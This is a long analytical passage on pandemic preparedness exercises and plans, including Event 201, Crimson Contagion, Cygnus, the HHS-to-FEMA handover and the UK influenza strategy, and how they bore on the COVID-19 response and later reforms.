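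Event 201's fictional disease, CAPS, was a highly contagious and lethal coronavirus that began on pig farms in Brazil (Pearce, 2019, *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*). Fifteen leaders from government, business, public health and civil society formed a "Pandemic Emergency Board" and discussed medical countermeasures, trade and travel, financial effects, and communication (Diplomatic Courier, *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*). Choosing a coronavirus required no special foresight after SARS and MERS, and the White House playbook had already covered coronaviruses.

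The organisers published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020. Thailand had already reported a case of COVID-19, and too few days remained for the recommendations to change national preparations. They mainly called for governments, international organisations and companies to cooperate. In the accompanying call to action, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners acknowledged earlier efforts to involve companies at the national or regional level but saw major gaps in global preparedness. In the final recommendation, they asked governments and companies to give more priority to countering false information before the next pandemic.

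The same centre had run Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018. Ten players, most of them former senior officials and one a sitting congresswoman, acted as presidential advisers in simulated NSC meetings. In the scenario, a fringe group that wants to reduce the human population releases a parainfluenza virus engineered to contain genetic elements of Nipah virus. Within a year it kills 150 million people, 15 million of them in the United States, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018).

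The centre drew six policy goals from Clade X. They included the ability to produce new vaccines and drugs within months instead of years, a national plan for using all of the country's health care resources in a catastrophic pandemic, and preparing the national security community for outbreaks. According to NTI, the White House merged its separate pandemic directorate into a larger one that same month.

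### Who had to act on the findings

Private exercises like Event 201 and government exercises like Crimson Contagion have different purposes. "Our exercises are primarily educational tools," Eric Toner, a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. He wanted policymakers and business leaders to see that a severe pandemic could disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis. The centre distinguishes Event 201 from exercises that test a particular organisation's procedures.

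A private organiser can choose a politically awkward scenario and publish everything, and the centre put videos of Event 201 and Clade X online. But Event 201's Pandemic Emergency Board existed only for the exercise. It had no staff and no plan to revise, and no government or company had to respond to the organisers. If the players changed anything afterwards, they did so voluntarily, through the positions they held.

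Crimson Contagion involved the agencies that would have to respond, so HHS could address each recommendation to a body with the power to act on it. For example, HHS advised the NSC to consider a working group on the conflicting directives, and advised Congress and the White House budget office to consider a $10 billion contingency fund. But the published report lacks the improvement plan that US exercise doctrine calls for. Its only appendix is a list of participants, and its recommendations generally have no deadlines.

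HHS was also in a weak position to demand corrections from other departments, because it couldn't assign them tasks during a pandemic and had no more power over them afterwards. Officials from four departments told GAO that no cross-department mechanism ensured that agencies carried out corrective actions. Agency heads were responsible only for their own agencies. A finding that involved two agencies, such as the confusion over whether HHS or FEMA would lead, could therefore remain open even if both dealt with their internal findings. The NSC was the obvious body to settle the question of who would lead, but HHS could only ask it to do so.

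Secrecy also reduced outside pressure. HHS limited the report to people who needed to know and told them to lock it away when unattended. It released the report publicly in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. Many state and private participants knew the findings from taking part, but in the autumn of 2019 legislators and journalists could not easily ask why the government had no money ready for a pandemic.

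### Do exercises improve real responses?

An exercise can help participants learn and prompt organisations to fix what went wrong. There is some evidence that participants learned from Crimson Contagion, but little that organisations fixed the problems it exposed. The broadest evidence on American exercises comes from GAO, whose auditors compared after-action reports from the previous decade with the early response to COVID-19.

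Repeated exercises had not fixed weak coordination between organisations. Of the 42 exercises for which GAO had detailed documentation, 28 had reports that stated which capabilities participants were practising, and 27 of those included coordination. Yet coordination was the most common area for improvement in the after-action reports that GAO analysed closely, and officials named it as a problem again in 2020.

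The exercises may still have helped. Agencies may have practised coordination so often because they knew it was weak, and coordination might have been worse without the practice. Evaluators look for problems, so a demanding exercise can produce more findings than an easy one even if the participants have improved. GAO closely read only 19 reports and did not check whether agencies had corrected each problem. Homeland security officials maintained that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009.

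The choice of subjects is easier to criticise. None of the 28 reports listed supply chain security as a capability under test, and only four individual exercises and one series listed logistics. Officials from five of the ten states GAO interviewed said they had felt underprepared for COVID-19 and that exercises had seldom tested large-scale logistics. One state's officials said nobody had rehearsed a long emergency with high unemployment. The officials spoke with hindsight, but the lists of capabilities date from before the pandemic.

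Organisers also struggled to attract participants. Officials in one state said that before COVID-19, some localities thought it a waste of time to rehearse something they thought would never happen.

A better test would compare similar places that did and did not hold an exercise, using measures such as how long a state takes to fill a hospital's request for masks. Feedback forms are not enough, because participants may leave an exercise more confident without performing better. The 12 states that took part in Crimson Contagion could be compared with the 38 that did not. GAO interviewed officials from both groups, but it chose the states to gather a range of views, not to estimate the effect of taking part.

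Simply comparing deaths in participating states with deaths elsewhere would be misleading. The participants included New York, which had one of the worst early outbreaks for reasons largely unrelated to the four-day exercise. States that volunteer may also already be better prepared. A fair study would need to account for how well each state performed before August 2019 and how early the virus arrived. Later chapters cover the British exercises Cygnus and Alice and a South Korean exercise from December 2019, which provide further cases but no comparison group.

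In August 2021 GAO recommended that the departments responsible for biodefence work together to monitor the results of exercises and real incidents, look for the causes of recurring problems and name the agencies responsible for fixing them. Three of the four departments agreed, and the Defense Department agreed in part. GAO had made a similar but narrower recommendation in 2009, for joint reviews after outbreaks of diseases that pass from animals to people. It later closed that one because the departments had not implemented it.

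## Who was meant to lead the COVID-19 response and who did

After the Crimson Contagion exercise, it was still unclear whether HHS or FEMA would run the response to a pandemic. In March 2020 the White House put FEMA in charge, five days after the agencies had issued a plan that assigned the role to HHS. In Britain, leadership also moved, from the health department to the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. Both governments departed from one of the clearest instructions in their plans. Whether they were wrong depends on whether the department named in each plan could have led the response.

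### The American plans

The 2016 directive that caused confusion in Crimson Contagion was Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44). According to FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), the agency's assessment of its own work up to September 2020, PPD-44 applies to domestic emergencies for which the president has made no Stafford Act declaration, and provides for the early choice of a lead agency to oversee the federal response. The Biological Incident Annex and the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan both name HHS as the lead agency, and the annex also assumes that there is no Stafford Act declaration.

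When the president makes a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA gains wide powers and money, while HHS keeps its own under the Public Health Service Act. The two agencies then have overlapping authority over the same emergency. An agency's lead role under PPD-44 does not extend to Stafford Act operations, but the directive has no rule for what the former lead agency should do next.

Since 2011, GAO had called for permanent leadership of American biodefence, with enough time, authority and money to hold agencies to account. In February 2020 it reported that nobody had clearly set out how departments on the committee overseeing the National Biodefense Strategy would make joint decisions, or who would enforce them. The health secretary chaired that committee. GAO was writing about priorities and budgets, not command during an outbreak, but its finding suggests that the health secretary had little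 power over other departments even before the emergency.

### From HHS to FEMA

President Donald Trump set up the White House Coronavirus Task Force on 29 January 2020. Alex Azar, the health secretary, chaired it until late February, when the president put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. HHS remained the lead agency but now worked under a White House body that did not appear in PPD-44, the annex or the crisis action plan.

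The National Security Council asked for an updated crisis action plan. Planners from HHS and FEMA met in the HHS operations centre and revised the 2018 edition's facts and assumptions to fit the new virus. They kept HHS as lead agency, with FEMA helping to coordinate. The new plan was dated 13 March, the same day the president declared an emergency under the Stafford Act and announced that HHS would stay in the lead.

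On 18 March the president and vice president told FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, that his agency would lead instead. They informed the state governors by video the next day. HHS then handed FEMA eight operational task forces on subjects such as testing, supplies and data. FEMA, created in 1979, had never led the response to a respiratory pandemic.

On 20 March the two agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group to make the main operational decisions. Its members were Gaynor, two assistant secretaries from HHS and an official from the CDC, and it met every day until 2 June. Supplies were so short that the group mostly decided which requests to fill first, and it urged states to use up their own stocks before asking for more. On 15 June HHS took the task forces back as working groups. By then the government had put vaccine development under a separate command, Operation Warp Speed.

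### What the handover cost

FEMA concluded that existing plans "did not account for FEMA taking a lead agency role during a pandemic" and that this had affected its ability to coordinate the response. Neither its headquarters nor its regional offices had current, comprehensive plans for leading one, according to FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report Key Findings and Recommendations*.

Some of the confusion was about who was in charge. Many staff had heard the announcement of 13 March but not the news of 18 March, so they still believed HHS was leading. Each task force nominally had one leader from FEMA and one from another department, usually HHS. Staff could not tell whether the two were equals, whether one was the other's deputy, or whether the FEMA leader managed only FEMA's people. Some received conflicting orders as a result.

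The task forces also duplicated work that FEMA's national coordination centre already did. The centre had its own supply section, and its staff did not know which questions to send there and which to the supply task force. Two to three weeks passed before anyone defined the task forces' roles within the centre. On 29 March, ten days after the transfer, the United States had about 103,000 confirmed cases, more than any other country.

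White House involvement added another line of command. Leaders at the coordination centre and in the task forces told FEMA's reviewers that the supply and data task forces often took instructions directly from the White House. Sometimes these instructions bypassed the head of the centre, and sometimes the task forces received orders from both the White House and the head of the centre. Senior officials believed that the centre had been included.

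Senior officials were generally more positive, describing the lines of authority as clear and the White House task force as quick to make decisions and remove obstacles. Both accounts may be accurate. Gaynor and one of the assistant secretaries sat on both the task force and the coordination group, so they learned of decisions directly. Staff further down had to work out from incomplete messages who had decided what.

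FEMA based its assessment on 244 interviews and more than 7,000 survey responses, which makes the evidence of confusion fairly strong. But the agency was assessing itself and did not examine the other departments. Its findings on leadership also don't include an estimate of how many shipments arrived late or how many people died because of the handover. FEMA reported that most of the problems eased as staff got used to the new structure.

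The decision to put FEMA in charge was still probably right. Crimson Contagion had shown that HHS could not assign tasks to other departments or pay for them, and FEMA could do both. GAO notes that in 2020 FEMA went beyond the supplementary help the annex provided for and managed logistics for scarce supplies. If the White House had followed the plan strictly, it would have left a national supply crisis to a department with few means of handling one.

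The mistake was not planning for the change of leader. Planners could have decided in 2018 what event would move the lead from HHS to FEMA, which staff would transfer and who would tell everyone else. Instead, agencies had to reorganise while the first wave was growing fastest. FEMA similarly recommended defining its role in a pandemic, agreeing in advance which agency pays for what, setting triggers for convening the coordination group, and rehearsing these arrangements.

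### Britain's lead government department

In the UK, the lead government department for an emergency is responsible for planning, response and recovery. For pandemics in England, this was and still is the Department of Health and Social Care. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that once the pandemic took hold, the Prime Minister, his office at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office led the response in practice, in place of the department.

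Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "too much was asked of DHSC" early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* lists the department's "misleading assurances" to the centre of government about how well it could cope among the reasons decision-makers failed to recognise the threat. The Inquiry attributed the resulting false impression to the health secretary, Matt Hancock, and criticised the department's top civil servant, Chris Wormald, for not correcting it (Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). A lead department that reports on its own readiness has a reason to sound confident, and officials at the centre had too little independent information to challenge DHSC's account.

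Hallett gave four reasons why a single department should not be responsible for what she calls a whole-system civil emergency, one that places demands on every part of government at once:

- The government assigns risks to departments whether or not they could grow into a whole-system emergency. A pandemic can cause social and economic crises that are outside a health department's field.
- Coordinating every other department is an enormous task, and a lead department has to do it on top of its daily work.
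- Preparation involves trade-offs between departments. If the health department wanted health facilities at the border, it would have to direct the Home Office to build them, and the departments for trade and foreign affairs might reasonably object. If it wanted financial support for people and businesses, the Treasury might object to the cost. The health department has no power to settle such disputes.
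- These emergencies cross the borders between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the department in charge must be able to coordinate with the devolved governments.

The argument about trade-offs is the most persuasive, because giving the health department more staff or money would not solve that problem. Only someone with authority over both the health department and the Treasury can decide between them. HHS had the same weakness in the United States. The workload argument is less persuasive, since the Cabinet Office would also need many more people and much more specialist knowledge to take over the planning.

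Hallett recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for preparing for whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office would take over, monitor other departments' readiness, help them correct problems, and refer unresolved ones to a committee of ministers. The recommendation covers preparation because the response had already moved to the centre of government. She wanted departments to prepare together, as they have to respond together.

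### The government's answer

The UK Government (2025) agreed in January that the Cabinet Office should do more, but kept the lead department model. It argued that the body with daily responsibility for a sector understands it best, and already has the relationships and the means to act. In a catastrophe, the Cabinet Office would lead the response, working closely with the department. The Prime Minister would still decide when the Cabinet Office should take over.

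The government described this as broad agreement with the Inquiry. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called it a rejection of this recommendation. In March 2025, Hallett replied in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* that the government had not fully accepted her proposal and that the Cabinet Office's larger role was unclear. She also found "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" in the response.

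The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) gave more detail in July. The Cabinet Office now leads jointly with the responsible department on each whole-system risk. It has written an internal plan for every catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over the response. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity. Other departments would deal with the effects on services such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them all.

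The UK Government's March response to the COVID-19 Inquiry's second report describes how it would organise leadership in a future pandemic (UK Government, 2026). COBR, the government's emergency committee, would manage the first phase. In a long emergency, ministers would then consider moving to a taskforce inside the Cabinet Office, with one ministerial committee for strategy and another for operations. Officials tested important parts of the taskforce in Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise in September and October 2025.

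### Who should lead before and during an emergency

There is a good case for keeping a named department responsible for each risk between emergencies. The health department already deals with hospitals, laboratories and medical suppliers every week, whereas a small central team would have to build such relationships for every risk on the national list. Central offices are also vulnerable when priorities change, as the White House's pandemic offices were in 2018 and 2025.

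A February 2022 review of the British government's crisis capabilities found that, in new kinds of crisis, departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Hallett cites the review against the lead department model, but abolishing the lead department could make departments more reluctant to take responsibility, because each could then treat the risk as another department's.

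But joint leadership can leave staff unsure whose orders to follow, as happened in FEMA's task forces, which had two leaders each. The British version is safer if the internal plans divide the work clearly, as the power cut example does. Its safety also depends on the Cabinet Office checking departments' claims about their readiness rather than just collecting them. The Cabinet Office says the boards it co-chairs with lead departments now meet more regularly and examine individual plans in more depth. Such scrutiny might have exposed the health department's false assurances in 2020.

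The thresholds are the weakest part of the arrangement. They are only a guide, the public cannot read them, and the Prime Minister decides whether to move to a central response. The circular triggers in the 2016 White House playbook had a similar flaw. A Prime Minister who underestimates an emergency could leave the department in charge long after the emergency has met the threshold.

Putting the centre of government in charge early is not enough to ensure an effective response. The United States had a White House task force by the end of January 2020 but still ran short of masks in March.

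## The UK's influenza strategy and whether following it would have helped

The British health department led on pandemics and was responsible for the country's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it too. Ministers launched it with a press release titled *UK one of best prepared for pandemic* (Department of Health, 2011), and many people in Britain and abroad still believed this in 2019. The government dropped the strategy almost as soon as COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

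Officials' mistake may have been ignoring their plan. But if the plan suited the virus badly, dropping it was sensible, and the mistake was not writing a better one in the previous eight years. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating what would have happened if the government had kept to the strategy.

### What the planners assumed

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* is based on a reasonable worst-case scenario in which half the population falls ill and 2.5 per cent of those people die, assuming no treatment works. Hallett applied these rates to the 2020 population of about 67 million and got 837,500 deaths. The figure of 750,000 often given in accounts of British planning comes from the same calculation for 60 million people. Local planners had a lower target of coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within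 three weeks.

The planners warned that the "reasonable worst case" was not a forecast. During the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, many people had taken "reasonable" to mean "likely". They therefore also wanted arrangements for milder pandemics, and made proportionality one of their main principles.

The planners' most important assumption was that the virus would spread too quickly to contain, either abroad or in Britain. They thought that trying to halt it would waste public health resources, and they doubted that local measures could buy time. Their evidence on air travel was mixed. Models indicated that cutting flights to the UK by 90 per cent would delay the peak by only one or two weeks, but that a cut of 99.9 per cent might delay the wave by two months. That would have been a large part of the wait for a vaccine, which the planners expected four to six months after scientists isolated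 the virus.

The planners' advice on other restrictions was similarly cautious:

- The government would presume against restricting large gatherings or public transport, because evidence of a benefit was weak and big events might help morale.
- Individual schools might close early in an outbreak, but most would stay open once the virus was established. Widespread closures were only for a pandemic with a very high impact.
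- People with symptoms would stay at home voluntarily. Legal compulsion was a last resort.
- The government would stockpile masks for health and care workers but not for the public.

The planners' economic estimate reflected the same approach. They assumed that half of all employees would miss about a week and a half of work through illness, costing roughly £28 billion in lost output. They included nothing for business closures because they did not expect any. Hallett puts government spending as a result of COVID-19 at more than £376 billion. Spending and lost output are different measures, but the gap gives some idea of how much the 2020 response differed from anything the planners had costed.

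The strategy divides a pandemic into five phases: detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery. In 2009 the UK was already well into its first wave when the WHO declared a pandemic, so the planners chose their own triggers instead of using the WHO's phases. The assessment phase, in which officials look for cases and isolate them, would begin with the first infected patient in the UK. The treatment phase would begin when doctors found patients with no link to any known case. These triggers are better than the circular ones in the White House playbook because officials do not have to declare anything first. But the second trigger depends on testing enough people to notice the unlinked cases.

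The planners thought a new influenza virus was the most likely cause of a pandemic, but wrote that the plans could be adapted to another disease. Their example was SARS "in health care settings", meaning outbreaks in hospitals rather than a pandemic. Officials later summarised the idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

### How closely COVID-19 fitted the assumptions

The table compares the planners' assumptions with COVID-19. The fatality figures come from Hallett's review of past pandemics.

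| Feature | Assumption in 2011 | COVID-19 | Effect on the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread without symptoms | Some people with few or no symptoms may pass on the virus | Common | Small, since influenza does this too |
| Incubation period | One to four days | Usually about five days, sometimes up to 14 | More time to trace contacts, but longer quarantines |
| Drugs | Stockpiled antivirals shorten the illness | No effective drug at first | The treatment phase loses its main tool |
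| Vaccine | Four to six months after scientists isolate the virus | About 11 months from the published genome to the first UK vaccinations outside trials | A longer wait for protection |
| Fatality | Up to 2.5 per cent of people with symptoms | 0.67 to 1.18 per cent of everyone infected | Within the worst case |

Spread without symptoms is a common but poor explanation for the failure of the UK's influenza plans, because the planners expected it. Hallett lists widespread symptomless infection in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. SARS did not spread this way, so symptomless spread was a much worse surprise for anyone who thought of the new coronavirus as another SARS than for anyone who thought of it as influenza.

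The lack of a drug was a bigger problem. In the strategy's treatment phase, a national telephone and web service would assess patients and direct them to collection points for antivirals, but in early 2020 no useful antiviral was available. Without drugs or a vaccine, only hospital care and limits on contact between people could reduce deaths, and the planners had presumed against most of those limits.

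COVID-19's longer incubation period weakened the argument against containment. Someone who catches influenza can infect others within two or three days, often before a contact tracer reaches them. Tracers had a little longer with COVID-19, although people could infect others before feeling ill, which reduced some of the extra time.

Much of the strategy suited COVID-19. The planners expected local hotspots, overwhelmed intensive care units, high staff absence and several waves, and they had planned for a deadlier disease than the one that arrived. The mismatch was mostly in how the government intended to respond to the virus.

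### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Two exercises in 2016 gave officials a chance to notice these problems. In Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise held in February, health officials discussed a hypothetical outbreak in England of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. A traveller had started a large hospital outbreak of MERS in South Korea the year before. Participants asked for three things that would have been useful in early 2020: a briefing on the Korean response, a system for collecting data on patients' contacts, and a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation.

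Exercise Cygnus, held in October, was much bigger, with about 950 participants over three days. It started in the seventh week of an influenza outbreak, so participants, like the Americans in Crimson Contagion, skipped the weeks in which a government decides whether to try to contain a new disease. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. Officials had finished acting on only about a third of them when COVID-19 arrived.

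The follow-up began reasonably well in 2017, when the Cabinet Office and the health department set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to coordinate the work across government. This work produced a draft pandemic influenza bill, which officials later used as the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020, so the exercise saved time in a real emergency. Other work did not get far. In February 2018 the board noted that planners needed a clearer definition of vulnerable people, but Hallett found that officials had done too little about it.

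Much of the remaining work stopped because the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the Inquiry that this preparation had also helped, because his department understood the supply of medicines much better by 2020. Both effects could be real, since preparing for a trade disruption can teach staff about medicine supplies but will not teach them how to trace thousands of contacts.

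Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would still have produced a better influenza plan, with more capacity in hospitals and care homes. Exercises before 2020 had not covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The lessons from Alice were closer to what the country turned out to need, but they came from a small exercise about a disease that officials handled separately from pandemics.

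Nobody revised the strategy itself. Officials recorded in November 2018 that it needed a "refresh", and in November 2019 that it needed one within six months. The Inquiry heard that a refresh meant minor updates. Officials did update some of the supporting science. The Department of Health's *Review of the evidence base underpinning the UK influenza pandemic preparedness strategy* collects later reviews of antivirals, masks, mass gatherings and school closures. But this did not lead anyone to reconsider the overall approach. Sally Davies, the chief medical officer until 2019, told the Inquiry it would have been helpful to look again at basic principles, such as whether to let influenza pass through the population.

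### How the government dropped the strategy

In her first report, Hallett concluded that the government never properly tested the strategy against COVID-19, did not adapt it, and effectively abandoned it. She identified four main flaws: the planners gave too little thought to preventing spread, considered only influenza, failed to work out what a proportionate response would be, and had no effective economic strategy.

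Hancock was even more critical. He called the assumption that the virus would inevitably spread a "flawed doctrine" and thought it a much bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. Hallett largely agreed with him about the strategy but held him partly responsible, because he had been in charge of it for a year and a half before abandoning it.

Hancock's distinction between the doctrine and the choice of virus is useful. If planners had prepared for a coronavirus but still assumed that nobody could stop it, they would have stockpiled different drugs and had much the same policy. Preparing to suppress influenza would have meant building testing, tracing and isolation systems that could also have helped against COVID-19. Suppression means cutting infections until the epidemic shrinks, whereas mitigation means slowing it enough to spread the pressure on hospitals over a longer period.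 Hallett found no reference to suppression in the strategy.

NHS England's High Consequence Infectious Diseases Programme treated containment as routine. It dealt with small outbreaks of dangerous diseases by testing patients, tracing their contacts and isolating them. But nobody had prepared to do the same for thousands of patients, because planners put large outbreaks under the influenza strategy, which held that containment was impossible. COVID-19 belonged to both categories. Hallett received no adequate explanation for the gap between the two programmes.

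The government may not have abandoned the strategy as quickly as her conclusion implies. On 12 March 2020 it stopped testing and tracing most people with symptoms outside hospitals and told them to stay at home. Large sporting events continued that week. A shortage of tests was a major reason for the change in testing, as the next chapter explains. Still, the 2011 planners had expected officials to stop looking for individual cases once the virus was spreading in the community, and had presumed against banning large events. Whether or not ministers were consulting the document, their policy matched it closely until 16 March, when the Prime Minister asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact.

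After that, the government improvised. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that there had been no guidelines for when to start a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. The Treasury had no economic plan for one either. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that nobody thought such a policy possible until China adopted it, and that he knew of no Western finance ministry that had planned for it. Hallett accepted that a detailed economic plan would have had limited use, but thought the Treasury could have listed the main options for pandemics of different types and severity.

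### The case for acting earlier

The Inquiry published its second report on 20 November 2025 and concluded that all four UK governments had done too little, too late. In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government acknowledged "a failure to respond quickly enough".

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. It comes from the kind of modelling in which researchers fit a model of the epidemic to records such as hospital admissions and deaths, then rerun it with the lockdown a week earlier.

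Edward Knock and colleagues published a similar result in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021). In their model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. The earlier lockdown could therefore have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

The estimate is lower than the delay formula in the first chapter gives. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by five, but in the model the delay only about doubles deaths. The difference makes sense if growth had already slowed after 16 March, when many people began following the government's advice.

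Some researchers think it had slowed even more. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021) that infections were probably already falling when the lockdown began. If he is right, the compulsory order mattered less than the advice before it. But the advice could also have come sooner, so his result weakens the case for compulsion more than the case for acting earlier. The Inquiry thought that a lockdown might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if the government had introduced lighter measures sooner.

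The estimate has other limits. The model assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as well as they did a week later, when the danger was more obvious. It stops at 1 July, but fewer infections in the spring would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the deaths avoided might only have been delayed. It also does not count the harm caused by the lockdown. The figure of 23,000 is good evidence that waiting was harmful, but it cannot show whether the whole policy was worthwhile.

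Acting earlier would have required ministers to depart from the 2011 strategy sooner. Keeping to it might have led to 360,000 to 630,000 deaths, according to a rough calculation that uses Hallett's fatality range and assumes the virus would have infected 80 per cent of 67 million people before a vaccine was ready. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published projections of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain with no response and about 250,000 with mitigation. Mitigation was closer to the 2011 approach but involved more restrictions than the planners had envisaged.

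Both calculations leave out how people tend to protect themselves when they see others dying, so they probably overstate how many would have died. By June 2023, the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, not far below the projection for mitigation, but these were spread over more than three years and several variants, and most people had been vaccinated by the end. Under mitigation, most of the deaths would have come within months, before there was any vaccine.

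### The case for keeping to the earlier advice

Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee take the opposite view in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that experts before 2020 were sceptical of broad restrictions and knew they would do harm, then abandoned their own advice without good new evidence. In their view, Western governments were too easily persuaded by China's apparent success in Wuhan, and people who raised the earlier doubts were treated as irresponsible. They also found that Democratic-led US states kept restrictions longer than Republican-led ones but had similar COVID-19 death rates until vaccines arrived.

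They are right about much of the earlier advice. British planners in 2011 found very little evidence that restricting mass gatherings would slow influenza. The WHO's 2019 guidance on non-pharmaceutical measures against influenza rated most of the evidence as weak. It recommended against ever closing borders, tracing contacts or quarantining exposed people, but governments did all three within months.

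This advice was about influenza, which matters more for tracing and quarantine than for lockdowns. Tracing contacts is a poor use of staff when the virus passes from one person to the next in two or three days, but it is more promising against a slower virus. Closing most workplaces is about as costly whichever virus is spreading.

Weak evidence that a measure works is also not evidence that it fails. Researchers could hardly have measured the effect of a national lockdown before any country had tried one. A planner in 2019 could reasonably conclude that the benefits of a lockdown were too uncertain to justify the harm. By mid-March 2020 the choice was different, because hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed and British infections were growing quickly.

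The earlier advice also varied. The WHO's 2019 guidance allowed for workplace closures and limits on internal travel in an exceptionally severe pandemic. In the United States, the CDC's 2017 influenza guidelines recommended that, in a severe pandemic, local officials consider closing schools, postponing large gatherings and asking people to stay at home if someone in their household was ill. American officials who followed these guidelines would have acted earlier on schools and events than British officials who followed the 2011 strategy, but neither document proposed a lockdown.

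The comparison of US states is harder to interpret. The virus reached dense north-eastern states first, before doctors knew how to treat it, and people everywhere changed their behaviour whether or not the law required it. Similar death rates could mean restrictions achieved little, or that states with worse outbreaks kept restrictions for longer.

Sweden came closest to testing this strategy, because it relied mostly on advice and kept schools for younger children open. Its excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 were among the lowest in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only a compulsory lockdown could have prevented a catastrophe. But its death rate in the first wave was several times higher than Norway's or Finland's. Sweden's Corona Commission concluded in 2022 that relying on advice had been broadly correct, but that the government should have taken stronger measures in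 February and March 2020.

Keeping to the 2011 strategy would therefore probably have led to more deaths than the government's actual response, mainly because the planners expected so little from attempts to slow the virus. Macedo and Lee's criticism is more convincing on the downsides of the response. Ministers closed schools and businesses without first comparing the likely benefits with the harm to children, patients with other diseases and public finances. Hallett does not share Macedo and Lee's overall view, but her finding about proportionality is similar. She treats lockdown as a last resort and wants governments to consider in advance which measures might prevent one and when one might become necessary.

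### Capabilities instead of plans

Christopher Wormald, the senior civil servant in the health department from 2016, told the Inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period". He said the department now thought about which flexible capabilities would let it assemble the right response to a particular disease. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, similarly argued that nobody can prepare a specific response to every possible emergency, but some abilities are useful in most of them.

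This explanation of what went wrong is only partly convincing. Britain had only one pandemic plan, which was eight years old and covered one type of virus. The planners had also built some capabilities, including stockpiles of antivirals and a service to distribute them, but they chose these because they assumed the virus would spread anyway, and a different assumption would have led to different capabilities. Hallett therefore asked for both flexible capabilities and a strategy that covers many scenarios, with the advantages and disadvantages of the main options worked out beforehand.

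On 25 March 2026, the government replaced the 2011 document with the DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). It defines capabilities as equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can be adapted to different pathogens. Planners must now consider five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sex, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Its principles apply to the whole UK, while its detailed actions cover England up to 2030. About £1 billion of investment supports the strategy, according to *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* by HEFMA, a trade body for managers of health service buildings.

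The biggest change is in containment. In 2011 the planners considered it a waste of resources to try to halt a pandemic virus. The DHSC strategy now aims to contain the first cases, supported by testing and contact tracing. The government accepts that it will sometimes mount a large response to an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic. Ministers may find this policy hard to defend after a few false alarms, as the 2009 pandemic showed.

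The worst case has barely changed since the 2011 strategy. The 2026 strategy takes its figures of 840,000 deaths and 1.34 million hospital admissions from the 2025 National Risk Register. At the highest rates in the 2011 strategy, half the population falls ill, and 4 per cent of those people go to hospital and 2.5 per cent die, which gives almost the same totals for 67 million people. The figures may still be a sensible upper limit for a respiratory pandemic, but they are for an outbreak that nobody tries to slow, so they help little in deciding which restrictions would be worth imposing.

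Officials rehearsed the new approach in Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025, before they had finished the strategy. Thousands of people took part, including officials from every government department and the devolved governments, as well as local emergency planners. HEFMA describes it as the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The organisers chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics to avoid practising for COVID-19 again, and the early findings influenced the strategy. The department promised to publish a full report in winter 2026. This is an improvement on the handling of Exercises Alice and Cygnus, whose reports the government did not publish until after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

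The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH Policy Response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy (2026)* welcomed the new approach but listed several areas that needed strengthening, starting with leadership and decision-making under uncertainty. Flexible capabilities make that problem more important because they leave ministers more choices during the emergency. A minister with enough tests and tracers still has to decide whether to use them when there are only a few cases and the danger is uncertain.

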